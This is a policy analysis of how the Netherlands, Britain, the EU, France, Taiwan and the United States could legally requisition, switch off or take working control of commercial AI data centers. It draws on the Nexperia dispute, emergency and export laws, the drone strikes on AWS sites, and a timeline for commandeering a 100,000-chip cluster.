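Both sides have since tried to replace what they lost. 任 reports that the Chinese business says it now buys its wafers in China and makes its chips almost entirely there, less than eleven months after the head office stopped supplying it. The company made these claims in state media, but other evidence supports the claim that it has kept operating. The head office is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers.

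The split left Nexperia's head office without actual control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the fourth quarter of 2025, and it removed them from its accounts with effect from 1 October. It recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, more than half its revenue of $2.04 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

Courts in the two countries are also working against each other. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan in damages in China, where a court has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan worth of shares in five Nexperia subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*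 (2026).

On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. In one of those claims, Wingtech had asked for all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation continued. The court allowed the officials it had appointed to ask investors about buying a stake, and set fines of up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

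### Controlling a company in two countries

Karremans wanted to keep European and Chinese sites dependent on each other, arguing that Europe could rely on Chinese packaging plants as long as those plants needed European wafers. That mutual dependence has largely broken down. Karremans defends himself by saying that Zhang was about to move the European half to China, which would have been worse. His concern seems reasonable, since the court found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. But nobody can know whether Zhang would have gone through with the plan.

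The order helped keep production in Europe, where Dutch officials could rely on the head office and on the British and German governments, but it did much less in China. The 1952 Act allows orders that must be carried out abroad, but Dutch inspectors could not enter the Dongguan plant, and its managers had the support of a Chinese owner and Chinese courts. The head office could withhold wafers and data from the plant, and China could withhold the finished chips from customers, but neither could force the other's factories to produce for it.

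Suppose a Dutch cloud company had engineers and control software in the Netherlands but its 100,000 chips in another country. A Dutch order might get the engineers to lock a customer out. If the host state objected, it could keep the chips, and local staff might eventually learn to run them without the head office. They would probably manage this faster than Nexperia's Chinese business did, because a cluster mainly needs electricity, working software and some replacement parts, rather than a constant supply of wafers.

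### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers have no ready-made power to requisition a data center in peacetime, but Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets them write temporary laws, called emergency regulations, once an emergency has begun or is about to begin. Parliament let the government make defence regulations in a similar way in 1939, but the 2004 Act sets much tighter time limits.

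Under the Act, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption of energy supplies, health services or "a system of communication". If an AI model were attacking the power grid, the government could probably make regulations to shut down the cluster running it. The government could not use the Act just to get more computing power for research.

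Emergency regulations under the UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including "provide for or enable the requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". They can also allow the destruction of property or prohibit particular activities. The government can make them only if the need is urgent and existing laws would be too slow or might be inadequate. The regulations must be appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights, and they cannot ban strikes or conscript people into the armed forces.

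The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Ministers must present them to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they last no more than 30 days. The government can make new ones, but using the example cluster for six months would require seven sets of regulations, each approved by both houses.

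Owners have more protection than the words "with or without compensation" suggest. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that taking property without reasonable payment is normally disproportionate. British courts can strike down emergency regulations that breach the Convention. However, temporary use or a brief shutdown might justify a smaller payment, or none.

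No British government appears to have used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health laws instead. In wartime the government might use the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown still holds that do not come from a statute. It used the prerogative to requisition merchant ships for the Falklands War in 1982.

The government may still have to pay compensation when it acts under the prerogative. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese army. In *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1965), Britain's highest court held that the Crown owed the owners compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which removed the right to such compensation, including retroactively. If British forces destroyed a computing cluster to keep it from an enemy, its owner might therefore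 get nothing.

### Can the European Union direct cloud companies?

The European Union has two laws that resemble the US system of rated orders, but neither lets it compel a cloud company to supply computing power. National governments remain responsible for their own security, so the EU laws mainly address shortages in the single market.

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 grants the stronger power. If a serious disruption causes a chip shortage that harms critical sectors such as energy, health or defense, the national governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, can declare a crisis for up to 12 months and may extend it. The European Commission can then require certain chipmakers to fill an order before all others at a fair and reasonable price. As in the United States, a company that complies is not liable to other customers for the resulting delays.

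The orders bind only chip plants with a special EU status and companies that accepted the obligation in return for public money. These plants are of little use for AI. For example, the factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building with partners in Dresden will make chips for cars and industry, using processes several generations behind those for leading AI chips. A cloud company might even benefit from a priority order, because digital infrastructure is one of the Act's critical sectors. The EU did not declare a crisis over Nexperia, and the power would not have helped with packaging plants in China.

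The second law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, has applied since 29 May 2026. It covers sudden, extraordinary events that severely disrupt trade within the EU. The Council can activate an emergency mode for up to six months and extend it. The Commission may then ask companies to give priority to crisis-relevant goods. A company can decline, but if it accepts, it must carry out the request.

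This law excludes semiconductors because the Chips Act covers them. It covers crisis-relevant services for some purposes, such as keeping them moving across borders, but its priority requests apply to goods. An operator that rents out AI chips supplies a service, so the Commission would have little basis for sending it even a voluntary priority request.

The Commission's plans for 2026 included a revised Chips Act and a new Cloud and AI Development Act. The main goal of the cloud law, as announced in April 2025, was to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. That goal concerns building new clusters rather than directing the use of existing ones. To create an equivalent of a rated order for computing power, the EU would have to make cloud operators, as well as chipmakers, subject to compulsory priority orders. Governments that regard defense as a national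 matter would probably resist.

### France can requisition services and people

France rewrote its requisition rules in August 2023 as part of a law on military spending. The government can now order requisitions in response to a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, the country's territory or the continuity of its institutions. It can also order them to meet its international defense commitments, so an attack on an ally could be enough.

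The president and ministers decide on requisitions by decree in the Council of Ministers. In urgent cases involving national defense, the prime minister can order a requisition alone. Requisitions have no fixed time limit, but they must be proportionate and end once they are no longer necessary. The government may requisition only if it has no other adequate means available in time.

The French rules cover people, companies, property and services, which avoids several of the problems in US law for the example cluster. Officials would not need to argue that a data center is a factory or that computing time is an article. They could requisition the cloud company's service, including the staff who run it, and leave the company in possession of the chips.

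France has also requisitioned workers. In October 2022, prefects, who represent the state in each region, used a separate public-order law to order some striking fuel depot employees back to work. Engineers running a cluster would be harder to supervise than a few pump operators, but the US government does not have even this power over civilians.

French requisition law compensates owners for direct, material losses but has traditionally excluded the profit they could have made. This exclusion would matter a great deal for AI chips, because their rent is more than twice their loss of value. A French requisition could therefore cost the state much less than a US one.

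### Taiwan's hold on new chips

Taiwan's chip production matters more than its own computing power, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, including Nvidia's. A Taiwanese order could determine who receives new chips, much as a US order to Nvidia could.

Taiwan's All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act of 2001 divides mobilization into two stages. In peacetime, ministries survey supplies, factories, research equipment and skilled workers, and can requisition some property for exercises. The second stage begins when war breaks out or is imminent, or in another grave emergency. The president issues an emergency decree with the cabinet's approval and must submit it to the legislature within ten days. If the legislature rejects it, the decree ends at once.

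During this second stage, the government can requisition goods, facilities, and the people who operate them. It compensates owners under separate rules. The Act sets no end date for mobilization. In early 2023 the defense ministry proposed a broader version but withdrew it within weeks, after critics objected to its provisions on the media and on collecting information about students.

Taking over a TSMC plant would not quickly give Taiwan's government an AI cluster. An advanced chip takes at least three months to manufacture, and an AI chip also needs specialized memory, most of which comes from South Korea. The factories rely on Dutch, Japanese and US machines whose makers help maintain them. Like Nexperia, TSMC depends on other countries at several stages, and those countries could stop cooperating. The government could more easily take finished chips or servers that had not yet left the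 island.

Taiwan's government might not need a formal order to get chipmakers to change their priorities. In January 2021, when carmakers were short of chips, Germany, Japan and the United States asked Taiwan for help. Its economics minister met TSMC and other manufacturers, and TSMC said it would give priority to car chips if it could increase its capacity. But TSMC made that promise in peacetime, and it might refuse a request to abandon its largest AI customers unless the government compelled it.

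### How the powers compare

| Law | Trigger | What the government can take or order | Who decides | Duration | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Preparation for an emergency | Limits on goods, or changes to them and their use | A minister, with the economics minister's agreement | Depends on the order; at most a year for Nexperia | Compensation for losses |
| Dutch Requisition Act | Exceptional circumstances | Ownership or use of property | Ministers, normally after a royal decree | No fixed limit | Compensation |
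| British Civil Contingencies Act | A serious threat to welfare, the environment or security | Almost any property | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister; Parliament must approve | 30 days, renewable | Optional in the Act, but human rights law normally requires it |
| EU Chips Act | A chip shortage that harms critical sectors | Priority for chip orders at certain plants | The Council, then the Commission | Up to 12 months, extendable | A fair and reasonable price |
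| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | A sudden crisis in the single market | Priority for goods, if the company agrees | The Council, then the Commission | Up to six months, extendable | An agreed price |
| French requisition rules | A present or foreseeable threat to the nation, or a defense commitment | People, property and services | The Council of Ministers, or the prime minister in urgent defense cases | As long as necessary | Direct losses, traditionally without lost profit |
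| Taiwanese mobilization law | War, imminent war or another grave emergency | Goods, facilities and their operators | The president and cabinet; the legislature must confirm | Until mobilization ends | Compensation under separate rules |

France has the clearest authority to use a commercial cluster for state purposes, while Britain's powers are as broad but expire quickly. Both have far fewer chips to requisition than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that less than a fifth of the computing power sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, and American companies own much of the computing power in Europe.

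## Who controls a data center in another country?

When a data center is in one country and its operator is headquartered in another, both governments can claim the right to give orders about it. The host state has authority over what happens on its territory (the territorial principle), and the operator's home state has authority over the company, even for what it does abroad (the nationality principle). Both principles are part of international law, which has no settled rule for choosing between them when the orders conflict.

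The host state has the stronger position in practice because it can send its police to the building. The company's home state cannot lawfully enforce its orders there without the host's consent. It also has to act indirectly when the company holds the data center through a local subsidiary, because a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. If an American company's subsidiary is incorporated in Germany, for example, the US government would have to order the American parent to use its control over the subsidiary.

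France and the United States tested these claims in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan barred American companies' foreign subsidiaries from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Dresser France, which belonged to a Dallas company, had compressors ready to ship. The French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services and made it deliver the compressors. The United States could not stop the delivery, but it punished Dresser France by cutting it off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the pipeline ban that November.

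### How many foreign data centers do American companies run?

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States. The search covered 193 countries and found projects in 123 of them. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. The projects represent about $360 billion of investment, some of it only planned. The study uses investment as a rough measure of computing power because few operators publish how many chips they have.

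| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of total investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because they tend to run the large ones. Their true share could be higher, since they account for about 75% of the investment when projects with no known operator are left out. It could also be lower, because the data include little information on projects in China, where American operators are much less common.

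The study also counts a company as an operator if it either runs the site or provides cloud services there. Some of these American operators may therefore control only the software, while somebody else runs the building. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the study found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

### What could each government do in a crisis?

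Suppose the example cluster is abroad, run by an American cloud company in a building owned by a local landlord. The host state could seize the building under its own emergency laws, order the utility to cut off the cluster's 200 megawatts of power, stop the company from shipping its 100,000 chips home, or detain the staff.

In July 2023 Russia put Baltika, the Russian business of the Danish brewer Carlsberg, under temporary state management. Carlsberg ended Baltika's licenses to make Carlsberg brands that October, and in November the Russian authorities arrested two senior Baltika managers. A cloud company thinking of locking a host state out of a cluster would have to consider the risk of arrest for employees still in the country.

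The home state could order the parent company to close accounts, revoke the local staff's access to its control software, and stop sending updates and spare parts. Closing an account takes effect almost immediately. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. Withholding spare parts would work much more slowly, because most of the chips would keep running for a long time.

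A government might also weaken this power by using it. Heim and colleagues warn that regulating AI through cloud providers could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. After one highly public shutdown, other host states would have a good reason to prefer a local operator.

Using a foreign cluster is harder for the home state. Title I of the Defense Production Act does not say that it applies abroad, and US courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The Pentagon could still send a rated order to the company's American headquarters, and the company might choose to fill it with machines in Frankfurt or Dubai. That would work only as long as the host state allowed it. An ally might allow it willingly, but a host that objected could forbid the work or cut the power. The split at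 Nexperia suggests that each government would probably end up controlling whatever was on its own side of the border.

### Do export licenses give Washington a claim on the chips?

US export law can apply to AI chips abroad even when no American company owns them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to export an AI chip, to re-export it to a third country, or to change who uses it or what it is used for within one country. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, so these rules could affect far more clusters than American companies run.

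Commerce extended the rules on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Renting 0.3% of the example cluster's capacity to such customers would exceed it.

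The rule also covers later changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Commerce is threatening their supply of new chips, not claiming the chips they already have. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce imposed the rule without the usual advance notice and comment. The department could presumably change the terms just as abruptly in a crisis.

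Officials may believe they can also order existing chips to be switched off. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that "bona fide operators" who otherwise followed the export rules did not have to stop using or servicing their chips. As Holland & Knight (2026) point out, the guidance does not define these operators, and the permission lasts only "until further notice from BIS". Export rules already forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally. An operator with American staff, bank accounts or suppliers would find it hard to ignore an order to switch off its chips, but a foreign government that had already seized the cluster might ignore it.

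The United States has been more willing to export AI chips to the Gulf. In November 2025 it allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 it exempted the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), G42 and American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon and xAI, from needing licenses for AI chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

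Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that only approved entities get this access, and that the UAE has committed to protect American technology. Washington could threaten to withdraw a company's approval. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls.

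These conditions do not give the US government ownership of the chips or the right to run its own work on them. But they could make a host state's seizure a breach of US export law, because a seizure changes the user. For example, the November rule requires licenses for Malaysia but exempts users headquartered in the United States. If Malaysia seized a cluster from an American company, the exemption would no longer apply and the new user would probably need a license. The UAE government already has approval, so a similar seizure there might not break any US export rule.

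### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

A third government may be able to destroy a cluster against the wishes of both the host and home states. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

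AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The zones are separate enough to survive a fire or a local power cut, but they are all within 100 kilometers of each other. Tom's Hardware reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments. The sites had fences, guards and cameras, which do not stop drones.

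More than six months later, AWS said it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had moved to other regions using backups or data they could still reach. A developer training a model on 100,000 chips could save its files in the same way but would struggle to find another 100,000 chips.

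Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. It is not publicly known whether these sites did any military work. But if the Pentagon used a rated order to put its own models on a cluster in the Gulf, an enemy would have a better argument for bombing the cluster, and the host state would have to provide most of the air defense.

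In April Iran also threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center for OpenAI in the UAE. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that Iran did not carry out the threat, and argues that data centers will become strategic targets, as airfields and missile silos did in the Cold War. The March strikes support this, but they are a single case, in a region within easy range of Iranian drones.

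### What investment treaties offer

If a foreign government takes a cluster permanently, the owner may be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. These treaties typically allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with prompt payment of the market value. The owner can take the host state to international arbitration without waiting for its home government to act.

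Arbitrators usually award money instead of ordering the property's return, and they are slow. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007. Arbitrators awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, which it then had to try to collect. A dispute that long would outlast an AI chip with a useful life of five years.

Many owners would have no investment treaty to rely on. The United States has one with Bahrain but not with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American company would be covered in those two countries only if it had invested through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with them. Many treaties also contain exceptions for essential security, and a short requisition with fair payment might not count as expropriation. A treaty with the UAE would not make the UAE pay for damage from Iranian drones, because host states normally promise only to take reasonable care to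 protect foreign investors.

### How much could one government command?

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing power. They start from an estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and add the 48% of the remainder that American companies operate. Using the figure for AI projects raises the total to 80%. But these totals combine machines in the United States, which the government could put to work, with machines abroad, which it could mostly only switch off.

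Epoch AI's figures give a better estimate for AI chips. Of the computing power sold since 2022, 72% is in the United States and 10% is in China, which leaves 18% in other countries. If American companies run 56% of that remainder, as they do in the study's AI projects, they operate about 10% of the world's total in those countries. If the projects with no known operator have the same share of American operators as the rest, the figure is about 13%.

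The US government could therefore lawfully command at most 72% of the world's AI computing power. The real figure is lower because companies can refuse rated orders for chips they use only themselves, and it would fall much further if the Defense Production Act expired. The government could probably get American operators to switch off another 10 to 13%, and might be able to use some of that with the host country's consent. It would have to rely mainly on export controls for the 5 to 8% that non-American companies run outside the United States and China.

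China could command the 10% on its own territory. In the study, Chinese operators accounted for only about 1% of the investment outside China, so Beijing could switch off very little elsewhere. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and Beijing could order them to run the state's work on those chips until the operator noticed and closed the account.

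## How quickly could a government gain working control of a commercial cluster?

A government can gain legal control of a cluster within hours, because it only has to issue a valid order and deliver it. It has working control once its own people or contractors can start a job on the machines and keep it running. That requires passwords, software and staff who know the site, so it can take weeks or months longer. A government that only wants to shut the cluster down needs little of this, since it can cut off the electricity in minutes.

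Evidence on timing has to come from business deals, older seizures and government computing projects. The closest comparison is Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that SpaceX owns and rented to Anthropic in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts it at 276,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the example cluster's 250,000.

### Finding the chips

Officials first need to know which data centers have suitable chips and who controls them. For a well-known site, they could work this out from satellite images, permits and company statements, as Epoch AI did for Colossus 1. But the federal government has had no up-to-date national list of large clusters since President Trump ended the 2023 reporting rule.

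The government is only beginning to count data centers. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, proposed an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity. It expects about 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency is taking comments until 26 January 2027 and does not state in its notice whether companies would have to answer. The survey is about energy, so it may not cover who owns the chips. The EIA plans to collect the answers under a confidentiality law that limits their use to statistics, so the Pentagon probably could not use them to choose a cluster.

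Voluntary surveys are unlikely to fill the gap. In March the EIA (2026) began a pilot that asked 196 companies in three regions about at least one data center each. When a Texas state agency asked data center companies about their water use, fewer than a third responded (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*).

Electricity records are more promising. In July the grid operator PJM proposed a registry of large power users whose supply it could cut during shortages (Aton (2026), *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The example cluster uses about 200 megawatts, so it would appear on such a list. Officials could use the list to find the building and its utility, though not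 necessarily the tenant or the owner of the chips.

Cloud companies know where their chips are and who rents them, so in an emergency the government would find this out faster by questioning them under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. The five largest US owners could probably answer within a few days. Smaller owners, and chips that belong to special purpose vehicles, might take weeks to trace.

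### Drafting and serving the order

A president can sign a seizure order in an evening, as Truman did with the steel mills. A rated order takes longer because the two sides have to settle its terms, which took twelve days for the ventilator contract. A cloud company can also normally take about three weeks to answer the order. Airlines in the Pentagon's reserve air fleet settle most such terms in advance.

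The contract for a cluster would also have to specify whether the department wanted any 100,000 chips or a single networked cluster, how many chips could be out of service at once, and who could log in. Without these terms, the company could comply with the order and still deliver something the department could not use.

### Moving the developer out

A cloud company can close an account almost immediately, but the customer may need much longer to recover. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its account, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. Other hosting companies were reluctant to take Parler because of its content. They would be more willing to take an AI developer, but the developer might not find another 100,000 chips to rent.

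A developer can move an AI training run by stopping it at the last saved copy and resuming on similar chips elsewhere. A saved copy of a model with a trillion parameters, including the extra data needed to continue training, takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which the developer could copy in about 20 minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Moving 10 petabytes of training data over the same connection would take about nine days. Companies that voluntarily move other services can take years. Netflix needed seven, from 2008 to early 2016, to move its streaming service to Amazon's cloud, because it rebuilt most of its software on the way.

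Giving the developer time to leave with its files would therefore delay the government by no more than a week or two. A normal commercial notice period would be much longer. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A rated order can override such a notice period, but an official might choose to honor it to keep the developer's goodwill, perhaps because the government also needed its model.

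If the developer was using the cluster to run a model for its customers, the disruption would spread to any hospitals, banks or government offices that relied on it. Officials would have to identify those users before closing the developer's account. The cloud company could not identify them because it sees only the developer's use of the machines.

Operators can also move faster than their engineers advise, but doing so can disrupt service. In late 2022 managers at Twitter estimated that it would take six to nine months to empty a data center in Sacramento. Elon Musk, who had just bought the company, began removing the servers himself on Christmas Eve, and his team moved more than 700 racks in about three days. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the service was unstable for the next two months, partly because other software still depended on Sacramento. A government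 could cause similar disruption if it rushed to take over systems that a cloud company used to serve thousands of customers.

### Passwords and encryption keys

A cooperative operator can create an administrator account for the government in minutes. Without that cooperation, officials could have guards beside the machines and still be locked out of them, because the software that controls a cluster may run in another building or state.

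San Francisco had a small-scale version of this problem in July 2008, when Terry Childs, an engineer who ran the city's main computer network, refused to give his supervisors the passwords. The police arrested him, but the city was locked out for about twelve days, until the mayor visited him in jail and he handed over the passwords. The network kept working throughout. In such cases, the people in charge commonly lose the ability to change a system well before it stops running.

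Officials would not need passwords if they erased the servers and installed new software. At eight chips per server, the example cluster has 12,500 servers. If each one needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, 50 technicians working eight-hour days would finish in about eight days. They would then have to do the same for the network switches and rebuild the system that assigns jobs. This work would take longer because the settings depend on the site's wiring.

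Erasing the machines would also destroy anything the developer had left on them, which hardly matters if the government has its own model. If it wants the developer's model, it needs the encryption keys, which the developer may keep outside the cluster. Without the keys, having the hardware for longer would not help the government decrypt the model's files.

### Why the engineers can leave

Large clusters break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a job using the example cluster's 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Meta's software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. A government could therefore run a cluster with few people at first if it had this software and someone who understood it.

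US law gives the government much more power over a company than over the company's engineers. A rated order binds the company but cannot force its engineers to work, because the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude. Engineers can normally resign without committing a crime, although sabotaging the machines is illegal.

The Supreme Court held in 1918 that military conscription does not violate the Thirteenth Amendment, so Congress could in principle draft engineers as soldiers. But the power to induct people expired in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. The existing draft law also covers only men up to 26, with some exceptions, which leaves out most experienced engineers. The Army could call up any engineers who were already reservists.

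Under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, the government can ask a court to suspend for up to 80 days a strike that threatens national health or safety. But the Act does not require any individual to work without consent, so a court order could delay a walkout without preventing resignations.

Mass resignations are plausible in this industry. Within three days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board reversed its decision. Microsoft had offered to hire them, which made leaving unusually easy. Employees of a seized cloud company might be more cautious, especially those on H-1B work visas, who normally have up to 60 days after quitting to find another sponsor or leave the country.

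Pay would probably keep more engineers in their jobs than legal orders could. The government could let the company keep paying salaries and add bonuses for staff who stayed six months. It would not need to keep everyone. The most valuable staff would be the few dozen who know the control software and the network, and losing them could be worse than losing several hundred others.

### Guards, clearances and classified work

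Soldiers or federal marshals could secure the entrances within a day, but securing the equipment would take longer. According to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), attackers can manipulate the control systems that data centers depend on, and US agencies have warned that state-sponsored hackers are already breaking into infrastructure networks to prepare for future attacks. Checking the cooling, power and network controls would probably take several weeks, although the machines could run in the meantime.

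Vetting the staff is slower. In late 2024 the government took about eight months on average to process a top-secret clearance. It can grant temporary clearances sooner, and the biggest cloud companies already employ cleared staff for their government business. But many engineers at a commercial cluster are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a clearance.

Before a computer system can handle classified information, an official also has to accredit it, which means formally accepting that it is secure enough. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months preparing a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, on a system with no internet connection. The work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, and the system still had to be accredited afterward. This is the best public evidence on converting a commercial cluster for classified work.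 An emergency conversion would probably take less time, because Microsoft was doing it for the first time and the accrediting official could accept more risk.

The government could also avoid much of the delay by keeping classified jobs on systems it had already accredited and moving unclassified ones to the commercial cluster.

### Loading a different model

Copying the government's model onto the cluster would be easy. A trained model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. Getting the model to run efficiently on unfamiliar machines takes longer, and training a new one across all 100,000 chips is harder still.

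The first part of Colossus 1 is the best-known example of rapid commissioning. Elon Musk announced in September 2024 that xAI had brought 100,000 H100 chips online in 122 days (Fortune, 2024). Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to IT-Online. It probably began on part of the cluster, since Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 of the chips were running three weeks before the announcement. A government taking over a finished cluster would not have to install the racks, but it might not have Nvidia's help or the engineers who designed the system, as xAI did.

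The 2026 handover of the same site is a better guide. Anthropic announced the agreement on 6 May and expected access to more than 220,000 chips "within the month" (Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). SpaceX's securities filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes capacity increasing through May and June at a reduced fee. The two sides therefore expected the handover to take four to eight weeks from the announcement. Epoch AI assumes Anthropic was using the site by 1 June, but bases this on the announced timeline rather than direct evidence.

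This was an easier handover than a requisition would be. By the time of the filing, SpaceX was training its next model at another site, Colossus II. Anthropic already had software for Nvidia chips, and it is using Colossus 1 to answer customers' queries rather than train models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Queries can run on small groups of chips, so a few faulty racks or slow connections do little harm. A government that wanted to train a large model should expect several more weeks of testing.

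Taking control of many clusters would not give the government a single training machine. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 even to two campuses a little over 10 miles away.

### Keeping it running

The electricity would stay on as long as someone paid the utility and the utility had enough power. The department would need to make sure that the grid operator did not disconnect the cluster during a shortage and that diesel suppliers could refill its generators. It could arrange both in a few days, unless the region was already short of power.

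Chips fail slowly enough that spare parts would not be an immediate problem. Faulty chips or faulty chip memory caused about half of Meta's unexpected interruptions. If half of those faults required a replacement, the example cluster would need about a dozen new chips a day. Without any spares, it would lose only about 2% of its chips in six months, although failed switches and cooling pumps could disable many more.

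A large transformer would be much harder to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks in 2025. A rated order could move the department to the front of the line, but the manufacturer would still need months to build it. An accident or attack that damaged the substation could therefore end the government's use of the cluster long before the chips failed.

### With a willing company

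Suppose that the president decides on Monday 4 January 2027 to use the example cluster. Suppose also that Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act, the Defense Department has the money and its own model, the cloud company cooperates, and its engineers stay. The right-hand column shows whether each duration is an estimate or comes from a precedent, though the precedents are only rough comparisons.

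| Date | What happens | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The department chooses the cluster and begins talks | Estimate |
| 16 January | The company accepts a rated order | Precedent: twelve days for the ventilator contract |
| 18 January | The developer saves its work and stops | Estimate |
| 27 January | The developer finishes copying its data | Estimate: nine days for 10 petabytes |
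| 1 February | The first government jobs run on part of the cluster | Estimate |
| 16 February | The government can use most of the chips | Precedent: Anthropic expected access to Colossus 1 within a month |
| 13 March | All 100,000 chips are available | Precedent: about eight weeks for the increase in SpaceX's filing |
| July 2028 | The cluster is ready for accreditation for top-secret work | Precedent: 18 months for Microsoft's system |

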